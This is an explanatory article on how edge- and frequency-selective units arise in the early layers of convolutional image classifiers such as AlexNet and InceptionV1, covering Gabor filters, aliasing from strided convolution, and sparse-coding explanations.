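# Edge and frequency selectivity in the early layers of convolutional image classifiers

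## What a convolutional unit computes, and what edge and frequency selectivity mean

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and produces a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. It works in layers, each computing new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Training gradually adjusts millions of weights until the scores are right on a large set of labelled photographs. Programmers don't choose what the numbers in each layer represent, yet the first few layers of networks trained this way develop much the same units, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, to one colour beside another, or to texture of a particular fineness. Researchers have examined these units most closely in two networks, AlexNet (2012) and InceptionV1 (2014).

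A unit is edge-selective if its response depends on whether an edge lies in its part of the image, and usually on the edge's angle. It is frequency-selective if its response depends on how fine or coarse the pattern is. Both properties come from the same arithmetic, and a filter with three weights is enough to show this.

### From pixels to a response

A grey image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A *kernel*, or filter, is a much smaller grid of weights. *Convolution* places the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products to get one number for that position. Repeating this across the image produces a new image. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, "filters find patterns they look like". The sum is large when bright pixels fall under positive weights and dark pixels under negative ones.

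The sum of products that a convolutional unit computes is a dot product. It equals the length of the kernel (as a vector) times the length of the patch times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how closely the patch resembles the kernel, so a poor match at high contrast can produce a larger number than a good match at low contrast.

A colour image has three grids of pixel values, for red, green and blue, so a kernel applied to it has three grids of weights, and all the products are added into one sum. A convolutional layer applies many kernels to the same input. Each kernel produces its own output image, called a *channel*, as in MIT's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024). The next layer's kernels span all of these channels, as the first layer's kernels span the three colours. A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer, computed with the same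 set of weights at every position of the image. Many papers call it a neuron.

The *stride* is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions, so a stride of 2 halves the width and height of the output. After computing the sum, the unit adds a constant that training also sets. It then applies *rectification*, or ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive results unchanged.

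The *receptive field* of a unit is the patch of the image that can affect its response at one position. The term comes from physiology. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington used it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and Hartline extended it to the area of the retina where light could make a nerve fibre fire. In a network, the receptive field of a first-layer unit is the size of its kernel. Deeper units have larger receptive fields because their inputs are units that each cover several pixels. Two 3×3 convolutions in sequence cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) credits the designers of the VGG network with this efficient use of small kernels.

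### An edge detector with three weights

Take the kernel (−1, 0, 1) and a single row of pixels $x$. At position $n$ the output is

$$y[n] = x[n+1] - x[n-1],$$

the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand one. On a uniform stretch the two neighbours are equal and the output is zero, however bright the stretch is. On the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 the six positions where the kernel fits give 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The output peaks at the step, and the peak is two positions wide because the kernel straddles the step at two positions. Reverse the row, so that it goes from light to dark, and the peak becomes −1, −1, which rectification turns into zeros. A unit with these weights responds to one polarity of edge and is silent for the other.

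Textbooks often print the same kernel as (1, 0, −1). Strictly speaking, convolution flips the kernel before sliding it, and the operation without the flip is called correlation, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain. In Middlebury's programming exercise *Gradients and Edges*, the convolution function does the flip and then applies the filter function. Neural-network software generally skips the flip but still calls the operation convolution. Skipping it doesn't matter, because training chooses the weights. In MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, the kernel also includes a factor of one half, so the output estimates the change in brightness per pixel.

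Now replace the step with stripes. *Spatial frequency* is the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern has per pixel. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, blur a low one, and the highest that a pixel grid can carry is half a cycle per pixel, when light and dark pixels alternate. For the algebra it is easier to use angular frequency, $w = 2\pi/\text{period}$. Let the row be $x[n] = \cos(wn)$. Then

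$$y[n] = \cos(w(n+1)) - \cos(w(n-1)) = -2\sin(w)\,\sin(wn).$$

The output is a stripe pattern of the same frequency, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, with its strength multiplied by a factor of $2|\sin w|$, called the *gain*. (With the half in front of the kernel, the gain is $|\sin w|$.) The gain is about 0.77 for stripes with a period of 16 pixels, 1.41 at a period of 8, and 2, its maximum, at a period of 4. It then falls to 1.73 at a period of 3 and to exactly zero at a period of 2.

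The kernel responds this way because its two non-zero weights sit two pixels apart. With a period of 4, pixels two apart are half a cycle apart, so the brightest pixel can lie under the 1 while the darkest lies under the −1. With a period of 2, pixels two apart are identical, and the subtraction cancels them. MIT's chapter also explains the zero by showing that the kernel is equivalent to taking the difference of adjacent pixels and then adding adjacent results, which cancels any pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The plain two-weight difference, without the adding, has a gain of $2|\sin(w/2)|$, which keeps rising up to the finest stripes. Both kernels give zero on a uniform patch and a peak at a step, so both would be called edge detectors, even though the plain difference responds most strongly to the finest texture and the other kernel doesn't respond to it at all.

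An edge detector is also a frequency filter. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes how any image, not just a striped one, is a weighted sum of sinusoidal patterns. Before rectification a kernel is linear, so its output for a sum of patterns is the sum of its outputs for each. How much it scales and shifts every sinusoid therefore describes the kernel as completely as its weights do. This no longer holds after rectification. For a unit several layers deep, the responses to separate stripe patterns don't add up to the response to a photograph, so a gain curve, which shows how strongly the unit responds to each frequency, is only a partial description of the unit.

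MIT's chapter illustrates the effect of frequency by filtering one photograph with derivative kernels of three widths. The narrow kernel brings out a zebra's stripes, while the wide one brings out more of the boundaries of objects. Both kernels detect edges, but which edges a unit picks out depends on its frequency band.

In a two-dimensional image, a filter can also be selective for orientation. Stacking three copies of the kernel and doubling the middle one gives the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2), (−1, 0, 1). This is the Sobel operator, a standard hand-designed edge filter. It takes differences horizontally and averages vertically. Its output on a horizontal edge is zero because each row is uniform. For stripes with angular frequency $u$ across the image and $v$ down it, the gain is $2|\sin u|\,(2 + 2\cos v)$. Vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels get a gain of 8, which drops to about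 5.2 when the stripes are rotated by 45 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees. The filter is therefore selective for orientation, but only loosely, since it keeps nearly two thirds of its response at 45 degrees. Tighter selectivity requires a larger kernel.

### Gabor filters

The standard formula for such a larger kernel is the Gabor filter: a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, use a version with a round envelope. Let $s = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ be the position across the stripes, measured from the centre of the kernel. The weight at the point $(x, y)$ is then

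$$G = A\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos(2\pi s/\lambda - \phi).$$

The cosine makes the stripes, and the exponential is a Gaussian (bell-curve) envelope that makes them fade out. $A$ only scales the whole kernel, while the other four parameters each control a different property of it.

- The orientation $\theta$ is the direction in which brightness oscillates. The stripes run at right angles to it, so $\theta = 0$ gives vertical stripes.
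- The wavelength $\lambda$ is the width of one light-dark cycle in pixels, and $1/\lambda$ is approximately the spatial frequency to which the filter responds most.
- The phase $\phi$ slides the stripes under the envelope. At $\phi = 0$ a positive stripe lies in the centre with negative ones on either side, which suits a thin bright line. At $\phi = \pi/2$ the centre is a crossing from negative to positive, which suits an edge. Adding $\pi$ to the phase swaps light and dark.
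- The envelope width $\sigma$ determines how many cycles fit in before the pattern fades. A wide envelope narrows the band of frequencies and orientations that drive the filter, and makes it less precise about where in the image they are.

One of the filters that Morita and Okuno use has $\lambda = 5.66$ and $\sigma = 2.201$ pixels. It holds roughly one and a half cycles before it fades. Its gain is centred near 0.18 cycles per pixel, and falls off around that centre as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07. That is a broad band. The three-weight kernel belongs to the same group: a one-dimensional Gabor filter with $\lambda = 4$ and $\phi = \pi/2$, sampled at three pixels, is (−1, 0, 1) up to scale. (Three samples are too few to fix the wavelength, and other values of $\lambda$ give the same three weights.)

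### Simple and complex cells

Vision scientists use Gabor filters to model real neurons, and the study of networks has borrowed much of its vocabulary from vision science. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while shining slits, spots and edges of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as *simple*. A simple cell has side-by-side regions, separated by straight boundaries, where light either excites or inhibits it, and a map of these regions roughly predicts the cell's response to any shape. Diffuse light over the whole field has almost no effect because the regions cancel. For cells with a narrow central region, tilting the best slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly. The other 70 cells were *complex*. They were equally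 selective for orientation, but the slit or edge could lie almost anywhere in the receptive field, and no map of excitatory and inhibitory regions accounted for their responses. Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and thought that further study might have shown some of these to be complex. Later physiologists distinguish the classes using moving stripes. In *Binocular Neurons in Parastriate Cortex*, a cell counts as simple if the part of its firing that rises and falls with the passing stripes exceeds its average firing, and otherwise as complex.

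Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models*, calls the Gabor filter the most commonly used model of simple cells, though he prefers derivatives of a Gaussian, which he can derive from symmetry requirements. He models a complex cell as a non-linear combination of simple cells. Two Gabor filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle, illustrate the idea. As stripes slide past, one response follows a cosine and the other a sine. The sum of their squares stays nearly constant because $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$. This sum still depends on the stripes' orientation and frequency, but hardly on their phase.

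The name *complex Gabor unit* is therefore used for a network unit that responds to an oriented edge or stripe whatever its exact position and whichever side is dark. The analogy with complex cells is loose, because a complex cell can be sensitive to which side is dark. One of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells responded to vertical edges anywhere in a region 16 degrees long, but light on the left excited it and light on the right inhibited it. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) lists frequency, angle and phase as the properties that should vary among the Gabor units of InceptionV1's first layer, but only frequency and angle for the complex Gabor units of its second.

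### InceptionV1 and its early layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, as an entry to that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs; the competition's version has over 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. According to *Summit* (2019), the network's top-5 accuracy is 89.5%, meaning that the correct class is among its five highest-scoring classes for 89.5% of images. The input is a colour image of 224×224 pixels, and every convolution is followed by a ReLU.

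The network begins with ordinary convolutions and continues with nine *Inception modules*, whose last layers have names such as mixed3a and mixed4e. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches and stacks their outputs as channels. The first branch is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position. The second and third apply 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, each after a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. The fourth applies *max pooling*, which takes the largest value in each small window, and then a 1×1 convolution. In mixed3a these branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 units respectively. Szegedy and colleagues kept the lowest layers conventional to save memory during training, and wrote that this was not strictly necessary.

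Interpretability researchers usually call the first five layers the network's early vision:

| Layer | Operation | Units | Grid of positions | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then 1×1 convolution | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 max pooling with stride 2, then Inception module | 256 | 28×28 | 27 to 59, by branch |
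| mixed3b | Inception module | 480 | 28×28 | 59 to 91, by branch |

That makes 1,056 units. The kernel sizes and strides determine each unit's receptive field, which limits what the unit can be selective for. A conv2d0 unit's receptive field is 7 pixels across. Stripes with a period of 20 pixels complete less than half a cycle in that window, so they are hard to tell from a smooth gradient. A mixed3b unit's receptive field can cover several cycles of the same stripes. It can also cover two different patterns side by side, which a unit needs in order to be selective for a change of texture.

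### What it means for a unit to detect something

Papers on these networks describe many units as detectors of edges, curves or fur. Calling a unit a detector means claiming that it responds strongly to the pattern and weakly to other things, and that later layers use its response as a sign of the pattern.

The three-weight kernel meets the first part but does badly on the second. A step in brightness from −1 to 1 gives a response of 2, and so do stripes of the same contrast with a period of 4 pixels, which contain no isolated edge. Someone who tested the kernel only on steps would call it an edge detector, while someone who tested it only on stripes would call it a detector of fine texture, even though both had measured correctly. Large networks contain starker cases. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces,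 cat legs and the fronts of cars, and calls such units *polysemantic*. This unit would look like a cat detector if it were tested only on images of cats.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units in mixed3b detect curves. They generated images by optimisation to activate each unit, and collected the photographs that activated it most. They tested each unit on artificial curves, and on straight lines and sharp corners, which should not activate it. As they rotated photographs, one unit's response faded and that of its neighbour in the family rose. They also examined how connections from the layer below produce each unit's response, which later units use it, and whether weights set by hand on the same plan produce similar behaviour. They acknowledged that these arguments do not fully rule out some rare other stimulus. The second part of a detection claim, that nothing else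 activates the unit, cannot be fully confirmed by testing because nobody can show a unit every possible image.

Evidence of how a network uses a unit comes from the later units that rely on it, which Olah and colleagues call its *clients*. The clients of curve detectors include units for circles and spirals, as one would expect if the network uses the detectors' output as a sign of curves. Even a full list of the images that activate a unit may not explain why a classifier has it. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred content on the other. Olah and colleagues think these detectors help to find the boundaries of objects, especially when the background is out of focus.

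## What the weights of the first layer show

The first layer's kernels are the only ones in a convolutional network that multiply pixels. The red, green and blue grids of each kernel together make a small colour picture, which researchers can print and look at. The dot product makes the picture meaningful. Of all patches with a given contrast, the one that produces the largest sum is the patch whose pixels are proportional to the kernel's weights, so a first-layer kernel is a picture of its own best stimulus. (Programmers usually subtract the average image from the input, which means that pixel values can be negative, as weights can.)

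Many published pictures rescale each kernel's weights separately, so that the smallest appears black and the largest white. A kernel with tiny weights then looks as vivid as one with large weights, which can hide problems. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noticed during training that a few first-layer kernels had grown to dominate the rest. They scaled down any kernel whose root-mean-square weight rose above 0.1, and called this step crucial.

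### AlexNet's 96 kernels

AlexNet has 96 first-layer kernels. Each covers 11×11 pixels in three colour channels, which makes 363 weights. The kernels move across the image with a stride of 4 pixels. Many look like Gabor filters, with stripes of various angles and widths. Others show soft blobs of colour, or one colour beside another.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on two graphics processors, with 48 of the kernels on each. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a summary of the AlexNet paper with the same title, the kernels on one processor are largely colour-agnostic, while those on the other are largely colour-specific.

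In a grey image the red, green and blue values of a pixel are equal, so only the sum of a kernel's three weights at that position matters. Real kernels lie between two extremes. At one extreme, the kernel's three grids are identical, so it prints as a grey picture and responds to total brightness, whatever the colours are. At the other, the three weights sum to zero at every position (say 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue), so the unit's sum is zero for every grey image, however sharp its edges.

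AlexNet's coloured first-layer kernels collected on one of its two processors, although nobody assigned them there. The wiring suggests how the halves could have diverged. Each second-layer kernel has 48 input channels, so it reads only the first-layer units on its own processor. The halves stay separate until the third layer, whose kernels span all 256 channels of the second. A coloured kernel is therefore useful mainly to second-layer units on the same processor. That explains why similar kernels might collect together, but not why they sorted by colour rather than, for example, orientation.

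### Missing frequencies and a stride of 4

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to use pictures of a network's weights to find faults in its design. They rebuilt AlexNet and got a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, against the 18.2% its designers had reported. In the first layer, they saw a mix of extremely high and extremely low frequencies, with few kernels in between. They judged this by eye and did not measure the kernels' frequency bands.

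Zeiler and Fergus found a second fault in the second layer. To see what activated a unit there, they took a photograph that activated it strongly, set every other activation in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. They undid the pooling using a record of where each maximum had been, rectified the result, and applied the same kernels flipped. The resulting pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

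Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart for the pattern they are taken from, so that a fine pattern appears as a coarse one. Take stripes with a period of 5 pixels, $x[n] = \cos(2\pi n/5)$. A first-layer kernel that responds to them produces, before rectification, an output with the same period. With a stride of 4 the network computes this output only at positions 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, which is to say at $n = 4m$:

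$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 4m}{5}\right) = \cos\!\left(2\pi m - \frac{2\pi m}{5}\right) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m}{5}\right) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi \cdot 4m}{20}\right).$$

The expression on the right is a stripe pattern with a period of 20 pixels, sampled at the same positions. Both patterns give the repeating values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, so later layers cannot distinguish them using this channel's samples.

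The kernel's selectivity removes part of the ambiguity. A kernel tuned to 5-pixel stripes hardly responds to 20-pixel ones, so a strong output still indicates fine texture. But the texture's layout is lost. After rectification the five values become 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31, and a second-layer unit receives much the same input as it would from fine texture that comes and goes every 20 pixels, although the stripes cover the image evenly. The sampled pattern also moves incorrectly, shifting four pixels to the left when the stripes shift one pixel to the right.

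A stride of $s$ pixels preserves stripes whose period is longer than $2s$ pixels and makes finer stripes appear coarser. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so its limit is 8 pixels. Its 11-pixel kernels can fit more than two cycles of 5-pixel stripes, so training can produce kernels whose output the stride then distorts.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the kernels from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The smaller stride lowers the limit to 4 pixels, so the 5-pixel stripes keep their period. Stripes with a period of 3 pixels are still distorted and now appear with a period of 6. The new first layer had more distinctive kernels and fewer "dead" ones, and the second-layer pictures no longer showed the artefacts. Top-5 error fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, and top-1 error, which counts only the highest-scoring class, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

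It is unclear how much of that gain came from the kernels. The new network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet keeps some channels separate on the two processors. Halving the first stride also makes the layer compute about four times as many positions, so later layers receive more input regardless of what the kernels look like. The disappearance of the artefacts is better evidence for the diagnosis than the accuracy gain, because the diagnosis specifically predicts it. InceptionV1, published the following year, uses the same kernel size and stride in its first layer.

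### Pairs of opposite sign

Gabor kernels in a first layer almost always come in pairs that are roughly negatives of each other, with dark stripes in one where the other has bright stripes. The pattern appears in InceptionV1 and other vision networks, based on inspection of the kernels rather than a published count.

Rectification makes these pairs useful. A rectified unit with the weights (−1, 0, 1) is silent for edges that go from light to dark, and a unit with the opposite kernel, (1, 0, −1), responds to exactly those. Between them, the two units retain everything. Writing $z$ for the sum before rectification,

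$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|.$$

When two first-layer filters are negatives of each other, a unit in the next layer can subtract one's rectified output from the other's to recover the signed value, or add the two to get a response that ignores which side of an edge is dark. Complex Gabor units in InceptionV1's second layer add outputs this way.

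A pair still gives no response at some positions. When an edge-type Gabor kernel is centred exactly on a stripe, its positive and negative weights fall on matching pixels and cancel, so $z$ is zero and both kernels in the pair output zero. A second pair, shifted in phase by a quarter of a cycle, responds most strongly at those positions. Four kernels with the same orientation and frequency, at phases 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can therefore cover every position of a stripe pattern.

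Rectification doesn't force a network to learn pairs. Each unit adds a trained constant to its sum, and if that constant were large enough to lift every sum above zero, one unit could represent both positive and negative sums. But that unit would respond even to a blank patch, and the next layer would have to subtract that baseline. This arithmetic shows how the pairs are useful, while theories of natural images and of learning address why training produces oriented kernels at all.

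### InceptionV1's untidy first layer

Most of the 64 kernels in InceptionV1's first layer are Gabor filters or colour contrast detectors, as in other networks, but they are less clean than usual. The stripes are uneven, and colours appear where a textbook Gabor filter would have none. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" calls the features "messy" for lack of a better word.

They also guess that the first-layer kernels are Gabor filters that training never finished forming. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, a number that describes how the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. The calculation works backwards from the output, and the gradient can become very weak before it reaches the first layer. Szegedy and colleagues built InceptionV1 before two techniques that make deep networks easier to train came into use: batch normalisation, which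 keeps the activations in each layer in a steady range, and Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments.

The guess is plausible, but the weights alone can't confirm it, since they don't record the gradients that shaped them during training. Results from a shallower network fit the guess only loosely. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the features of their eight-layer network through training and found that the lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training images), while the upper layers took 40 to 50. Gradients evidently reached the first layer of that network, but in InceptionV1 they have to pass through many more layers.

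### How far the pattern holds

Gabor filters and colour contrasts are common in first layers but not universal. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network built entirely from convolutions, without max pooling, that learns the usual Gabor filters only in its third layer. Someone who inspects only the first layer can therefore miss a network's oriented filters.

The first-layer kernels also depend on the input and the training task. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without labels, on groups of images found by clustering. With ordinary colour photographs as input, most of the first-layer kernels captured only colour, which shows that training AlexNet on natural images does not always produce mostly oriented filters. When the images were first passed through a Sobel filter, the kernels acted like edge detectors. This is weak evidence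 that training finds edges by itself, because the Sobel filter had already extracted them.

Each of these observations comes from a single network. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 filters from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks. The networks perform 11 tasks and come from 71 training sets, though 355 of the networks are ImageNet classifiers. A filter here means a single 3×3 grid that connects one input channel to one output channel, so a first-layer kernel on a colour image counts as three.

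Nobody can look at a billion filters, so Gavrikov and Keuper described each with nine numbers. They scaled every filter by its largest weight and applied principal component analysis, which finds nine basic 3×3 patterns such that every filter equals the average filter plus a weighted sum of the patterns. The early patterns account for as much of the variation as possible. To compare two groups of filters, they made a histogram of the weights on each pattern and measured how far the histograms diverge:

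$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \, \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_i, Q_i).$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two groups' histograms for pattern $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of the variation that the pattern explains. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

The basic filter patterns look similar for most tasks and most kinds of training image. The main exception is a type of network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, whose filters are close to random. Retraining the small network ResNet-9 from different random starting weights changed the distribution of filters by less than 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, the change reached 0.026. These results suggest that training produces much the same mix of filters each time, at least for a single design trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small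 images.

Among classifiers, Gavrikov and Keuper found the largest differences between networks in the first and last tenths of the layers. They cite this as evidence against the common advice to reuse early layers unchanged when adapting a classifier to a new task. The differences in the early layers suggest that first layers do not all contain the same mix of filters, but part of the effect may be noise. A first layer with 64 kernels has only 192 filters to spread over histograms of 70 bins, so two such layers can differ by chance. Even if the mix does differ, the layers could still contain the same types of filter in different proportions.

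A larger limitation for studying Gabor filters is that the database contains only 3×3 filters. This excludes AlexNet's original first layer and InceptionV1's, and a 3×3 grid is too small to determine the wavelength of a Gabor pattern. The database can show that small filters have similar statistics across networks, but not that the networks share a set of striped, frequency-selective units.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that, on average, 12% of the filters in a layer have weights that are all close to zero. In about one layer in ten, more than half do. The filters also become less varied with depth, with average entropy falling from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, equivalent to going from between five and six equally important patterns to about three. This is most pronounced in networks far larger than their task requires. Classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading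 changes to the image have more varied filters and almost no near-zero ones in their deeper layers.

In some newer networks, the kernels in deep layers can be inspected too. An ordinary kernel adds up weighted values from every input channel. A *depthwise* kernel works on one channel only, and a separate 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. Each depthwise kernel is therefore a single grid of weights, which can be displayed as a greyscale image at any depth. Babaiee and colleagues (2024–25) automatically clustered millions of these kernels from all layers of trained networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) summarises their finding that the kernels fall into a few classes resembling Gaussian functions and their derivatives. Babaiee and colleagues' "master key filters" hypothesis reduces the set to eight filters.

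These shapes closely resemble those in AlexNet's first layer. A Gaussian blurs the image, passing low frequencies. Its first derivative has a positive lobe beside a negative one, like an edge-type Gabor filter with about one cycle under its envelope. Its second derivative has a central stripe flanked by stripes of the opposite sign, like a line-type Gabor filter. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* fits such idealised filters to the kernels of networks based on ConvNeXt, a design that uses depthwise convolution, and reports that they model the learned kernels well. Performance is almost as good when the idealised filters replace the learned kernels.

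In a deep layer, though, a derivative-shaped kernel takes as input a map of another unit's responses, so it is not an edge detector in the usual sense. If that unit responds to fur, the kernel marks where fur begins or ends. The clusters describe how networks compare neighbouring positions, but they leave out the 1×1 convolutions, which determine which channels the network combines.

The most recent sorting of a full first layer comes from Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, who examined the 64 first-layer kernels of ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer classifier. They describe three types:

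- Monochromatic kernels contain a smooth gradient of one colour across the whole receptive field, and respond to broad variations in illumination or background.
- Colour-opponent kernels have two nearly complementary colours side by side, like the colour contrast units of other networks.
- Gabor-like kernels have stripes at a particular orientation and spatial frequency.

Kihara and colleagues do not count how many kernels belong to each type, and the network whose kernels they sorted was trained in an unusual way. They were studying event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel. They started with a network trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures, then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary photographs to reproduce that network's class probabilities. The three types are clearest when the ResNet-34 learned only from those probabilities, without the correct labels.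 That version classifies 53.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.9% for a normally trained ResNet-34.

The normally trained network's first layer, by contrast, shows noisy, high-frequency patterns. ResNet-34 uses batch normalisation, one of the techniques InceptionV1 lacked, so an untidy first layer can occur even with it. The visual comparison is imperfect because the published pictures stretch each kernel to the full range from black to white, which makes a nearly empty kernel look like strong noise. The correlation between adjacent weights, which is calculated rather than judged by eye, is 0.391 in the normal network and 0.575 in the one trained only on the event network's probabilities. In a third version, trained on both labels and probabilities, it is 0.398, almost the same as in the normal network.

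Kihara and colleagues also found, for each kernel in one network, the most similar kernel in another. In the first layer, the average cosine similarity between the weights of matched kernels was between 0.53 and 0.58 for every pair of networks. Random kernels of the same size would score about 0.2. The first layers therefore have much in common even where they look different, but most kernels have no exact counterpart. In the next group of layers, the best matches averaged only 0.14 to 0.16.

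### Where the method stops

Each kernel in AlexNet's second layer consists of 48 grids of 5×5 weights, one for each first-layer unit that feeds into it. A large weight in the seventeenth grid makes the second-layer unit respond more when the seventeenth first-layer unit is active at that position. A picture of the grid shows where that input matters, but not what the first-layer unit detects. Zeiler and Fergus gave this as the reason researchers had mostly confined such pictures to the first layer.

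Multiplying the weights of successive layers together does not reliably show what a deeper unit detects, because rectification comes between the layers. Without rectification, two successive convolutions would equal one convolution with a larger kernel that acts on pixels. Suppose a second-layer unit adds the outputs of two opposite-sign Gabor units with a weight of 1 each. It computes $|z|$, where $z$ is the first Gabor unit's output before rectification, so it responds to an edge whichever side is dark. Multiplying out its weights adds the first kernel to its negative, which gives zero at every pixel, so the picture is a blank grey square even though the unit detects edges.

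## Theories of why training produces oriented, frequency-selective filters

Training adjusts a classifier only to give the right category, yet its first layer usually develops Gabor-like kernels and colour contrasts. A full explanation has to account for why these kernels are oriented, why they respond to a limited band of spatial frequencies, why many are localised (the stripes fade out instead of continuing indefinitely), and why some are coloured. Researchers have looked for the cause in photographs, convolution, symmetry and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most of their theories explain only some of these properties.

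### What photographs have in common

The power of a photograph's sinusoidal components falls roughly as one over the square of their spatial frequency, so nearby pixels tend to be alike. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found a correlation above 0.5 between pixels ten apart. Because power is concentrated at low frequencies, low-frequency filters in the first layer of trained networks have much larger responses than high-frequency ones, according to *Convergent Learning* (2015).

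The power spectrum doesn't record where anything is. Shifting each sinusoid in a photograph by a random amount leaves the spectrum unchanged but destroys the edges, which exist only where many sinusoids line up. Edges are also sparse. A Gabor filter gives a small output at most positions in a photograph and a large one at a few, which *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) considers plausible when each region contains only a few prominent oriented structures. A standard measure of this is *excess kurtosis*. For an output $s$ with mean zero it is

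$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^4]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]^2} - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive for a distribution with many values near zero and a few large ones. Its minimum is −2, which occurs when a variable is always 1 or −1 with equal probability.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which image patches vary most. It uses only the correlations between pixels, which contain the same information as the spectrum, and it produces stripes that cover the whole patch. The spectrum alone can therefore yield frequency-selective patterns, but localisation depends on more than the spectrum.

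### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ from which any patch $x$ of a natural image could be built using only a few at a time. Their method, *sparse coding*, minimises

$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the coefficients $a_i$, such as $S(a) = |a|$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The algorithm finds the best coefficients for each patch, then adjusts the patterns. It learned oriented, localised patterns like the receptive fields of primary visual cortex without using labels. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe this as support for Barlow's hypothesis that the brain codes perceptual data efficiently.

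The penalty helps explain the result because it favors patterns that can represent a short edge with few coefficients. A pattern shaped like the edge needs only one. Building the same edge from stripes that span the patch takes many stripes, most of which are needed to cancel the others outside the edge.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997) reached a similar result with *independent component analysis* (ICA), and put it in their title: *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters*. A common version of ICA first *whitens* the patches, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then looks for the weights whose output is least Gaussian:

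$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \mathbb{E}\,[G(w \cdot x)], \qquad \text{for example } G(s) = s^4 - 3.$$

After whitening, no direction stands out by its power, so the choice of $w$ depends entirely on the non-Gaussian structure, such as edges.

Neither method involves convolution, layers or object categories, so natural images are enough to produce such filters if the objective rewards sparsity or independence, which a classifier's objective does not. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) looked for a connection between these methods and classifier training by following three convolutional networks as they trained on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer sums began near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during the rise and sharpened afterwards. ICA on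 100,000 ImageNet patches of 64×64 pixels gave similar filters.

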